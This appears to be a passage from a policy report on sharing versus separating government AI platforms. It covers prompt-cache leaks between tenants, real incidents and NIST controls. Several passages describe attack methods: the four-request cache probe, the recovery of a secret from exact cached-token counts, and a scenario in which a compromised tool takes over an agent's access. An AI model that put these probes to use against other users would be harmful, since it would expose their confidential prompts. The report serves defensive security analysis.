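|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing found | Hits in 100% of requests | No sharing found |
| Fireworks | No sharing found | Clear difference in response times | No sharing found |
| OpenAI | No sharing found | Hits in 4.8% of requests | No sharing found |

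Fireworks shared its cache among all customers in 2024 but had apparently separated them by the end of 2025. OpenRouter's pooled credentials undid that separation. The OpenAI result is weaker than the others because its 4.8% hit rate is far below Fahey's threshold for a positive result, which was hits in more than half of the requests. But a random prompt shouldn't produce any hits between separate accounts, so the 4.8% probably reflects a real but irregular leak. Fahey tested only one model from each provider.

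Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, looked for the cause inside the gateways. Their basic test has four requests:

1. Customer A sends a long random prompt.
2. Customer B sends the same prompt.
3. Customer A sends it again.
4. Customer B sends an unrelated prompt.

They read the number of cached tokens from each answer. The sequence 0, 1,408, 1,408, 0 means that B reused A's text, while 0, 0, 1,408, 0 means that the gateway kept A and B separate. The third request shows that the provider had stored the prompt. Without it, a zero for B could also mean that nothing had been stored.

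Sun and colleagues ran this test on five open-source gateways, including LiteLLM, with two customers sharing one provider credential. All five leaked with both OpenAI and Anthropic. None of them gives each customer a separate provider credential by default. Three choose a credential separately for each request, so adding credentials spreads each customer's prompts over more caches instead of keeping the customers apart.

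Routes within one gateway can also differ in whether they keep customers apart. In the program Sub2API, the route to Grok models added a value derived from the customer's key and kept customers apart, but the general route for OpenAI-style requests didn't. If one gateway sends requests through another, the second can overwrite the customer's identity and reopen the leak. The leak appeared in two of nine valid attempts on one commercial service built with Sub2API and in one of eight on another, so a single test that finds no leak is weak evidence that customers are kept apart.

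Sun and colleagues listed 28 popular model labels on OpenRouter by weekly traffic before testing any of them. They found reads between accounts on 12, got a negative result on one and no clear result on 11, and left four untested. On one route, the leak disappeared in all five trials when each customer supplied a separate provider credential, as it had in Fahey's test.

They also recovered unknown text on one commercial route, which Gu and colleagues could not do. The secret was eight words long, and the attacker knew the four candidates for each word, so there were 4⁸ = 65,536 possibilities. The attacker guessed all eight words correctly. The attack worked because this route reported the exact number of cached tokens. A correct word raised the count by one, and network noise, which disrupts timing attacks, did not affect the count. Hiding or rounding the count would make the attack much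 harder. Of eleven Grok labels they checked on one gateway, one reported exact counts and two reported counts only in blocks of 128 tokens.

A larger vocabulary quickly makes the attack impractical. The experiment took 258 requests, which would take about a minute and a half at USAi's limit of three calls per second. If each word could be any of 2,048, the same method would need 98,370 requests, or about nine hours from one key, far longer than the five minutes that USAi's cache entries last. An attacker who only wants to know whether somebody is using a particular document doesn't need to guess words. The document only has to be long enough to be cached, though the test can show only that someone behind the credential is using it, not which agency.

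A government platform may not be able to get enough separate credentials. According to Sun and colleagues, OpenAI separates caches by organization and doesn't offer additional organizations through self-service. Anthropic allows 100 separate workspaces per organization on its own service, enough for the 85 or so agencies that GSA expected on USAi by the end of 2026. But USAi reaches Claude through cloud companies, and Sun and colleagues report that Amazon's and Google's clouds separate caches only by organization. Pennas and colleagues instead report that Amazon's Bedrock separates them by account and Google's Vertex AI by project. If they are right, GSA could separate the agencies by opening an account or project for each one. Whether agencies on GovAI Hosting have separate caches also depends on which report is right, because they have separate accounts within one government program.

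Alternatively, the gateway can separate customers only after any public opening that they all share, much as Addagada proposes. Sun and colleagues replayed 5,713 recorded requests and estimated that this would raise costs by only 1.7% to 2.5%. If USAi's answers include the cached-token count, two agencies that use it could check the present arrangement with the four-request test, though they should get GSA's permission first.

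In all three audits, the researchers attacked only their own accounts. The results show that customers were exposed, but not that anyone exploited this to read another customer's prompt.

### Asana's tool server

Asana sells software that companies use to plan projects and assign tasks. In early May 2025, it introduced an optional MCP server that let customers' chatbots work with their Asana data. On June 4, it found a bug that could have exposed one organization's data to users in another.

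Asana said in a notice quoted by UpGuard (2025) that the bug may have exposed information "to other Asana MCP users". According to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025), the information could include tasks, project details, comments and uploaded files, and Asana estimated that about 1,000 customers were affected. That estimate covers customers whose data other users might have seen and doesn't establish how many had data read. No outside attack was involved.

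Asana also said the exposure was limited to what the "MCP user" had permission to see. This presumably means the user whose data leaked, since someone at another company would have had no permission to see any of it. If so, an employee with access to only a few projects could expose only those, while an administrator's connection could expose nearly everything. This is a reason to give an agent fewer permissions than its owner has, even when nobody is attacking the agent.

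TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* puts the exposure at about a month, which assumes the bug was there from the launch. Asana took the server offline on June 4 or 5. SANS (2025), a security training organization, reports that it stayed offline through June 17. Asana also reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect by hand. The published accounts don't explain what went wrong in the code, so other operators can't easily check whether they have the same bug.

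### Flawed hosts, stolen tokens and a compromised package

Other incidents closely match attackers in the threat model. In 2024, Wiz, the company that later disclosed the flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, found flaws at several AI hosting services that could have let one customer reach others' data. These services run models that customers upload, so a hostile customer can already run its own code on the shared machines.

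In August 2025, attackers stole access tokens through Drift, a chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft. An access token works for whoever holds it until it expires or someone cancels it, so the attackers could open the customer accounts connected to Drift without having to deceive the agent. A government gateway that stored its tenants' credentials would have the same weakness.

In 2026, attackers compromised the LiteLLM package. Separate systems can't prevent this kind of supplier attack, which is especially damaging in a gateway because the gateway holds the keys to its model providers.

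No comparable leak between tenants of USAi, GenAI.mil or GovAI appears to have become public by late November 2026.

### Outages and deliberate shutdowns

To repair its tool server, Asana cut off all of the server's customers for almost two weeks, including any whose data had never been at risk. It had little choice, since the server might have been showing customers one another's files. A serious leak in a shared layer is likely to be followed by an outage for everyone who relies on it.

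Ordinary faults can also affect many customers at once. In October 2025, a fault in the address records of one Amazon database service disrupted Amazon's data centers in northern Virginia, and many other companies' services that relied on them, for most of a day. USAi gets models from three clouds, so if one failed it could still offer models from the other two, provided its own gateway and login service weren't in the failed region. An agency whose assistant works with only one model would still lose the assistant if that model's cloud failed.

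### The removal of Anthropic's models

A platform can also lose a supplier because of a government decision. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company and the Pentagon disagreed over the terms for using Claude. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use what it buys for any lawful purpose.

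GSA announced the same day that it was removing Anthropic from USAi and from the Multiple Award Schedule, the list of products that agencies can buy at negotiated prices. It also ended the agreement that made Claude available to all three branches of government, according to Nextgov's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026). The order affected agencies well beyond USAi. Claude's users included Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where it was available to nearly 10,000 staff, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026).

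On March 26, a federal court in California temporarily blocked the directive. In early April, about five weeks after the removal, GSA withdrew its announcement, restored Anthropic's earlier status and said it would offer the company's models in GSA Chat, the assistant for its own staff.

The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic took a separate course because it rested on two laws. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) describes the two cases:

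| | Defense procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court and date | District court in California, August 27, 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, September 25, 2026 |
| Decision | Set aside the label of "supply chain risk" | Upheld it, by two votes to one |
| Main reasoning | The law requires an adversary who sabotages or subverts a system | The law covers anyone who may manipulate a product, whatever the motive |
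| Effect | The Pentagon can't use this law against Anthropic | The Pentagon can exclude Claude and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work |

The California judge also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), she wrote that the Pentagon's risk assessment was based on a misunderstanding of the technology, which the company could have corrected if asked.

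In the Washington case, the majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government version after delivery, but the judges considered it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Every model supplier trains its models and can usually update them. The ruling could therefore give the Pentagon a basis for excluding other suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs, and a shared platform could lose their models too.

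By late November 2026, civilian agencies could use Claude again, and USAi listed Anthropic's models. GSA had expanded its agreement with the company on October 27, offering a 40% discount on usage with no minimum purchase (MeriTalk, *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*). The Pentagon's exclusion remained in force. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by November 20, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because of the court's record in similar cases.

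Neither spare servers nor separate platforms protect against this kind of loss, because the order applied to every agency however it bought its AI. Sharing mainly made the removal faster, since GSA could remove the models for all its tenants at once. It also made a replacement easier to find, because USAi already offered models from other companies.

Switching to a replacement model could raise or lower an agency's security risk. Models can differ widely in their misuse of other users' passwords, as tests with owner tags by So and colleagues showed. An agency that might lose its model at short notice should test the likely substitute in advance, including against attacks.

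### What caused the failures

The table sorts the cases by cause. It includes two faults from earlier sections that affected real products. One is the Nvidia container flaw, and the other is that the live memory service checked which customer was asking but not which agent.

| Cause | Cases | Did it need anything specific to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| One cache or credential for many customers | Seven providers in 2024; OpenRouter and other gateways in 2025 and 2026 | Yes, the prompt cache, although the loss of the user's identity is an old problem |
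| A fault in the separation of customers' data | Asana; the memory service | No |
| Weak separation between programs on one machine | The hosting services that Wiz examined; Nvidia's Container Toolkit | No, though AI hosts often run code from their customers |
| Stolen credentials | Drift | No |
| Compromised software from a supplier | LiteLLM | No |
| Loss of a common supplier | Amazon's outage; the removal of Anthropic | Only the removal, which arose from limits on a model's use |

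If the seven providers count as one case and the gateways as another, there are ten cases, and only three needed anything specific to AI. Asana is in the second row because of its effects, since the exact fault isn't public. None of the ten required anyone to trick a model with hostile text. A government platform would therefore do well to start with controls that other software has long needed, such as checking permissions on every request, using short-lived credentials and verifying packages before installing them.

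The public record probably undercounts attacks on the models themselves, so the ten cases don't show that such attacks are rare. A leaked file or a stolen token may leave evidence that an investigator can recognize, but a cache probe looks like an ordinary request with a short answer. An operator who logs only the time, the model and the number of tokens would have little chance of identifying one. A successful prompt injection can also pass for a mistake by the user or the model.

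### Why the record gives no rate

A published incident proves that a certain failure can happen in a service with real customers. Calculating how often it happens would also require the number of unpublished incidents and the number of similar services that had none, and neither is available. Even for the Asana bug, which may have exposed an estimated 1,000 customers, the percentage affected can't be calculated without knowing how many customers had connected to the tool server.

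Audits are better in this respect because the researchers know how many services they tested. Gu and colleagues found caches shared among all customers at 7 of 17 companies (41%), but they chose the companies themselves and usually tested only one or two inexpensive models at each. At least five companies then made changes, so the figure was out of date when it was published. Sun and colleagues fixed their list of 28 OpenRouter labels before testing, which makes it closer to a proper sample. They got 12 positive results, one negative and 15 unknown, so the share of labels that leak could be from 43% to 96%, even if the negative result holds for every route.

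The lack of public leaks on government platforms is also weak evidence. If leaks happen independently at an average rate of r per platform per year, the chance of seeing none in t platform-years is

e^(−r × t)

By late November 2026, USAi had run for about 15 months and GenAI.mil for almost 12, so their combined operating time, t, was about 2.25 years. If every leak becomes public, the chance of seeing none falls to 5% only when r, the number of leaks per platform per year, reaches about 1.3. A clean record over this period is therefore compatible with a rate above one, or with a rate of about 2.7 if only half of leaks become public.

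Better reporting could gradually narrow this range. GSA has drafted a contract clause for AI systems that includes rules for reporting security incidents, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. The clause could give GSA a fuller count of its contractors' incidents, but agencies and outside researchers could use the count only if GSA published it, along with the number of systems it covers.

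## How security requirements trade interoperability against isolation

Nobody knows how often shared layers fail, so officials largely rely on written requirements to decide how far to separate tenants. Some push agencies to keep their information apart, and others push them to reuse systems and exchange data.

Interoperability is the ability of agencies, models and tools to exchange data and requests through common interfaces. It doesn't require shared machines, because two agencies can run separate systems and connect them in an agreed format. But if twenty agencies all connect directly to one another, they need 190 connections (20 × 19 ÷ 2), each with its own rules to maintain. With a common gateway, they need only twenty. Agencies that want to exchange data can therefore end up with a shared layer, even if none of them set out to share processors or caches.

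### Four NIST controls, applied to a cache and a gateway

US federal agencies select safeguards, called controls, from NIST's catalog *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). Each control has a code, a short requirement, an explanation, and optional additions called enhancements. Many requirements contain blanks for the agency to fill in. NIST published the current revision in 2020, and applying it to a prompt cache takes some interpretation.

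AC-4, the information flow control, governs where information may travel rather than who may open it. The agency writes a flow policy, and the system must enforce it internally and on connections to other systems. In the earlier example of the poisoned letter, a benefits agency's agent saved a false summary in a store that a tax agency also searched. Under AC-4, before accepting the summary, the store could check whether the benefits agent may write to the tax agency's area. One enhancement compares labels, so that a Top Secret file can't go to a Secret destination. A label can also forbid combining a set of personal data with other data sets.

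Labels work less well once a model has read the text. If a prompt contains one page that the tax agency is allowed to see and one that it isn't, the answer could draw on either. The cautious policy is to give the answer the strictest label in the prompt, but this will also block many harmless answers.

Another enhancement keeps encrypted traffic from bypassing the flow checks, for instance by decrypting or blocking it. A shared gateway that decrypts traffic can read every tenant's prompts. This weakens the protection of tenants who pay for confidential computing to keep the operator out, unless the gateway also runs in protected memory.

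NIST's SC-4 control requires systems to "prevent unauthorized and unintended information transfer via shared system resources." NIST gives the example of a user who obtains a resource that an earlier user has released. The LeftoverLocals flaw, which exposed data left in graphics memory, clearly violates this requirement.

A shared prompt cache is harder to classify. The second tenant never receives the first tenant's stored numbers, only a faster answer. NIST's explanation of the requirement also excludes covert channels, including timing channels, in which someone manipulates a shared resource to get around flow restrictions. An assessor could therefore fail a cache shared between agencies under the one-sentence requirement, because the faster answer unintentionally transfers information, or pass the same cache under the explanation. Even the exclusion is open to argument, because researchers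 often reserve "covert channel" for two parties who cooperate in secret, and the victim of a cache probe doesn't cooperate.

The stricter reading seems better because the requirement itself makes no exception for timing. A related rule for government contractors, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-171 v2*, supports it slightly by listing "cache memory" as a shared resource, although NIST probably meant a processor's built-in cache. Neither reading helps on the least sensitive systems, because SC-4 is in NIST's Moderate and High baselines but not its Low one, according to CSF Tools' *SC-4*.

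Under SC-31, the control that covers timing channels, the agency identifies possible covert channels and estimates how much information each could carry. The estimate is easy for a cache probe that reveals only "fast" or "slow", since each call yields at most one bit. At USAi's limit of three calls per second, a user with one key can learn at most 3 bits per second, or about 1,350 bytes an hour. That rate is low, but a bidder can learn from a single bit that an agency is reviewing a rival's contract, so the agency would also have to consider what each bit reveals.

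NIST says that eliminating timing channels usually reduces performance significantly, which is consistent with the slowdowns researchers measured with separate caches. It also recommends measuring channels on the working system, because laboratory results can differ. But NIST's control baselines, published in SP 800-53B, don't include covert channel analysis (SC-31) at any level, so an agency gets this analysis only if it or the operator decides to add it.

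NIST's SC-7 control on boundary protection requires the operator to monitor and control traffic at the system's outer edge and at "key" internal interfaces. NIST lists gateways among the devices that do this, and USAi's checks on API keys and permitted models are controls of this kind. Because the cache is inside the boundary, SC-7 covers traffic between tenants there only if the operator designates a key interface between them, a decision that agencies that only use the platform don't make.

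The enhancements to SC-7 support both shared and separate gateways. One limits the number of external connections because fewer are easier to monitor, which favors a common gateway. Another isolates components that serve different missions, which favors several. A third lets the operator cut off one component while the rest keep running, so a platform could suspend a single compromised agency. That ability might not have prevented the two-week outage for Asana's customers, because the fault there was in the separation itself.

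NIST also warns that telecommunications services shared by many customers can increase risk even when the contract includes security terms. That warning also seems to apply to USAi, because a contract is the main safeguard GSA lists against misuse by the companies that process prompts.

**SC-39 (process isolation)** requires every running program to have its own execution domain, such as a separate range of memory addresses. Ordinary operating systems provide this. An inference engine can therefore meet the requirement without separating its tenants, because one process handles the whole batch of requests.

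Giving each agency its own process would separate them, but each process would normally need its own copy of the model. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes 140 GB, so twenty copies would take 2.8 TB, not counting space for the agencies' prompts. NIST adds that hardware separation is generally harder to compromise than software separation, but the GPUBreach attack, which rewrote a graphics card's page tables, shows that compromise is still possible.

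SC-7 and several other controls leave open the choice between physical and logical separation. On a shared platform, the operator makes that choice for the common parts, and the tenants inherit it. An agency that inherits SC-4 from USAi should therefore ask what GSA decided about the cache, because that decision isn't clear from the control's name alone.

### The unfinished overlays for AI

NIST fills in such blanks for particular kinds of systems through overlays. An overlay is a fully specified set of controls and guidance, adapted from a baseline, as NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* explains. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for five uses:

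- generative AI, such as assistants
- predictive AI
- single agents
- systems of several agents
- AI developers

Progress has been slow. As of its October 20, 2026 update, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, offered only an annotated outline for predictive AI, dating from January. Both agent overlays were still proposed use cases, without a draft that an agency could apply. The update renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS, following the presidential order that replaced the term AI.

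Rules about agents that belong to different agencies would fit most naturally in the overlay for several agents. None of the five uses specifically covers an operator that serves many organizations, so the overlays might not address batches and cache entries. Until NIST publishes drafts, agencies with separate systems may each interpret SC-4 differently. A shared platform would apply one interpretation to all its tenants, so their protection would depend on how strict it is.

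### Logical and physical separation in cloud rules

Federal agencies use the FedRAMP program to assess cloud services and reuse one another's assessments. Its baselines build on NIST's, so a service at the Moderate or High level must meet NIST control SC-4. The NIST controls behind these baselines allow agencies to share equipment if software keeps the agencies apart.

The Defense Department adds its own impact levels, which depend on how sensitive the information is and how much harm its loss would do (DISA's *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* covers the definition). It publishes one guide for cloud companies, DoD's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), and another for the programs that use their services. At Impact Level 5, the level at which GenAI.mil operates, the separation rules distinguish two groups of neighbors, according to Microsoft:

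| Neighbor on the same cloud | Separation at Impact Level 5 |
|---|---|
| Another Defense Department or federal tenant | Logical separation is enough |
| Anyone else, including state and local governments | Physical separation |

The cloud company must also limit potential access to the data to employees who are US citizens. Microsoft, which sells services under these rules, is paraphrasing them, but the consultancy InfusionPoints (2024) also reports physical separation from non-federal tenants at Level 5 and "strong virtual isolation" at Level 4. An older edition of the rules let a Level 5 project run inside a Level 4 service if the project's computing and storage were physically separate. InfusionPoints adds that by June 2024 the department no longer documented that arrangement as acceptable.

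The impact-level rules give a tenant much more assurance about outsiders than about other tenants at the same level. A commercial customer can't attack a Level 5 tenant by flipping bits on a shared graphics card, because the two aren't allowed to share one. The citizenship rule narrows the group of possible insiders at the cloud company. But two military commands, or a command and a civilian agency, may share a processor, a batch and a cache if software separates them. The Defense Department doesn't appear to have tightened SC-4 to address this. *SC-4 Information in Shared System Resources*, an unofficial reference from myctrl.tools, lists the control for Levels 4 to 6 with no requirements specific to the department.

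A cloud company can count its FedRAMP authorization toward Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Levels 4, 5 and 6 if it adds DoD's extra controls, according to the assessment firm Schellman. FedRAMP High alone isn't enough for Level 5, according to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 5 (IL5)*. DoD's guide for programs, the *Cloud Computing Mission Owner SRG* (2025), excludes missions above Secret, so any frontier models the Pentagon puts on its top-secret networks, as it plans to, will come under other policies.

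### Rules that favor reuse

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda that encourage agencies to share. M-25-21, on the use of AI, promotes sharing and reusing code, models and data across government. M-25-22, on purchasing, tells agencies to avoid depending on a single vendor, for example through contract terms that let them move their data and models elsewhere. It also bars vendors from training commercial models on an agency's nonpublic data without consent.

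Agencies can reuse each other's AI tools without sharing a serving layer. If one agency gives another the code for its invoice assistant, both can run it on separate machines with separate credentials. The second agency saves most of the development work but inherits any flaws in the code. Running both agencies' assistants on one platform saves more work, but it adds the risks of shared caches, logs and administrators.

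Portability also has a security benefit. After the February 2026 order to stop using Anthropic's models, an agency could replace them faster if its prompts, tools and records worked with another supplier. USAi makes such a switch easier, but an agency could still become dependent on USAi if it builds its permissions and agents around features that no other gateway has. An agency concerned about lock-in should therefore check that it can export its logs, settings and indexed documents in a usable form from a government platform as well.

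Incident reports under GSA's draft contract clause for AI could help a platform operator notice that the same fault had affected several agencies. They could also help agencies with separate systems if GSA passed the warnings on.

### Joint guidance on agents

On May 1, 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026; CISA, 2026). The agencies ask organizations to give agents as few privileges as possible and to limit how far a failure can spread.

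One of its hypothetical scenarios closely resembles the procurement assistant described earlier. An organization gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. In the logs, this looks like a trusted agent doing its job, which delays discovery. The scenario combines a confused deputy with an account that hides who is really acting.

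To prevent this, the guidance recommends a separate cryptographic identity for every agent, credentials that expire when the job is done, and a fresh check before each privileged call. In a second scenario, which shows why the fresh check is needed, a customer-support agent keeps using permissions that the system approved at startup, so an attacker who controls one of its components can use account-management functions that should need new approval. The attacker then moves to neighboring agents that handle billing and refunds, because the organization hasn't separated them properly.

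These recommendations don't fit well with USAi's API keys. If an agency's assistant runs three agents through the same key, USAi can't give each agent its own permissions, and its log will record all their requests under that key.

On the choice between central and separate controls, ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend both:

| Centralize | Separate |
|---|---|
| One policy decision point that checks each request | High-risk agents in their own domains |
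| A trusted registry of agents | A distinct identity and limited role for each agent |
| Unified audit logs of exchanges between agents | Agents with no ability to write to the logs |
| | Several independent monitoring systems |

Interoperability and isolation are compatible if the central service makes decisions but holds little data. To approve a payment, it needs to know the agent, the user, the action and the account, but not the full text of the invoice. It also doesn't need the finance system's password, which could stay in the agency's own gateway. An attacker who broke into the central service could then approve bad requests but couldn't read the agencies' documents there. An outage of the central service would still affect every agency. The guidance recommends that agents stop in uncertain cases and that systems keep working in part when something fails. Each agency would have to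 decide which functions can safely continue without the central check.

The guidance also suggests having redundant agents check each other's outputs and having several agents approve moderately important actions. Because models often make the same mistakes, three approvals may provide little more protection than one.

The guidance's broadest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to prioritize containment and reversibility over efficiency. The guidance isn't binding, and current government practice doesn't clearly follow this recommendation. The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, helped write the guidance, yet the department runs more than 100,000 custom agents on a platform for sensitive unclassified information. Many of those agents may only do harmless work such as formatting reports, but the published counts don't separate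 them from agents with access to sensitive records. GovAI follows the recommendation more closely by limiting its services to low-risk uses, though its gateway can also carry PROTECTED data.

### The case for one platform

Supporters of consolidation point first to the mistakes that small teams make. For example, vLLM has an option for separating tenants' caches, but someone has to know about it and turn it on. Suppose twenty agencies each run their own engine for several internal offices, and each has a 10% chance (an invented figure) of overlooking the option. On average, two agencies would leave their offices exposed to one another, and the chance that all twenty get it right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A single expert team running a shared engine would have to get it right only once. NIST recommends a variety of technologies but acknowledges that variety adds complexity and management work,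 which can lead to mistakes and unauthorized settings.

A large operator can also fix a flaw in one place and demand answers from suppliers. Amazon or Google has more reason to explain how it batches requests to a customer that brings in dozens of agencies than to a small agency with one assistant.

The most distinctive argument for consolidation is that a shared platform can detect attacks that no single agency would notice. Suppose each of twenty agencies normally rejects about 10 requests an hour, and an attacker adds 3 rejections at each. If rejections arrive independently, an hourly count that averages N typically varies by about √N. At one agency that is about 3, so the attack is hard to distinguish from normal variation. Across all twenty, the count averages 200 and typically varies by about 14, so the 60 rejections the attacker adds are much easier to detect.

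| Who is watching | Normal rejections | Extra from the attack | Random variation | Extra ÷ variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agency | 10 | 3 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| The platform | 200 | 60 | 14.1 | 4.2 |

If an attacker spreads 60 requests across the agencies, each agency's count rises by 0.9 times its usual variation, which is unremarkable, but the platform's total rises by 4.2 times its usual variation, which should trigger an alert. If the attacker sends all 60 to one agency, the attack is easier to detect in that agency's count, which rises by about 19 times its usual variation, than in the total, where the increase is still only 4.2 times. An operator should therefore watch both the total and each agency's count.

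The calculation somewhat overstates the platform's ability to detect attacks, because real rejections come in bursts when a popular application breaks. It also assumes that the attack produces rejections, which a cache probe normally doesn't. To find probes, a platform would have to look for repeated requests with nearly identical openings.

### The case for separate systems

Those who favor separate systems object first that agencies' data differ in sensitivity. Federal rules generally rate a system by the most sensitive information it holds. If one of twenty agencies has data rated High and the rest have data rated Moderate, the operator can run the whole platform at High, exclude that agency, or divide the platform. Running everything at High makes the other nineteen agencies pay for protection they may not need, and dividing the platform gives up some of the savings from sharing it.

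Joining data can also make them more sensitive. A list of suppliers, a staff directory and a travel calendar may each be fairly harmless, but an agent that can search all three might work out which officials are meeting which bidder. NIST's labels against combining sets of personal data are meant for this problem, but somebody has to foresee the harmful combination, much as somebody has to foresee the harmful actions for the lists of forbidden actions in Bounded Agents.

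The other main objection is that a single fault can affect every agency. A single expert team is less likely to overlook the cache option, but if it does, all twenty agencies are exposed to one another. NIST warns that privileged functions in one physical domain can become a single point of failure, and it recommends diverse technologies to reduce common-cause failures. A faulty update can also stop every agency's work at once. An operator can reduce this danger by updating a few tenants first, but only if it can run two versions side by side, which is already a form of separation.

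Those who favor separate systems also distrust the monitoring that supporters of a shared system value. To find subtle attacks across agencies, the operator may need the text of prompts as well as counts, and a store of twenty agencies' prompts would be an attractive target for a spy or a dishonest insider. Logging only counts, tool names and hashes of prompt openings would reveal less and could still expose some repeated probing.

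The argument for sharing is stronger for patching, identity formats and detection, where a common team does work that small agencies would do badly. Because credentials, restricted documents and full-text logs cause the most damage if they leak, the argument for separating them is stronger. An agency's confidence in sharing the remaining parts, mainly the model and the cache, should depend on whether it can verify the operator's settings. An operator gives the agency a reason to share them by publishing its cache scope, permitting tests between tenants and providing attestation of its engine, but not by merely promising "logical isolation".

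### Sharing or separating each component

In the last column, "Gap" marks a question that the requirements leave open.

| Component | What agencies gain by sharing it | What separating it costs | What the requirements provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One copy to store, test and update; fuller batches | A copy for each agency and idle processors | Impact Level 5 demands physical separation only from non-federal tenants; M-25-22 favors the ability to change suppliers. **Gap:** whether different agencies may share a batch |
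| Prompt cache | Faster answers when agencies use the same opening | Duplicate entries and slower first tokens | SC-4 forbids unintended transfers at Moderate and High. **Gap:** whether that includes response times, and whether entries belong to a user, an agency or everyone |
| Gateway | One place to patch, set limits and watch traffic | Rules and repairs to maintain at every agency | SC-7 requires controlled interfaces; ASD's ACSC recommends a central policy decision for each request. **Gap:** how many agencies' credentials one gateway may hold |
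| Identity | Agencies can recognize each other's staff and agents | Translation between different identity systems | ASD's ACSC recommends a distinct identity for each agent and a record of delegated permissions. **Gap:** how to match one agency's permissions to another's |
| Retrieval index | One current copy of common manuals; searches across agencies | Duplicate documents and more copies to correct | AC-4 requires enforcement of a flow policy, with labels as an option. **Gap:** which label a model's summary should inherit |
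| Logs | Detection of attacks spread over several agencies | Investigators must combine records after an incident | ASD's ACSC recommends unified audit logs that agents can't alter. **Gap:** whether an operator may keep every agency's full prompts together |
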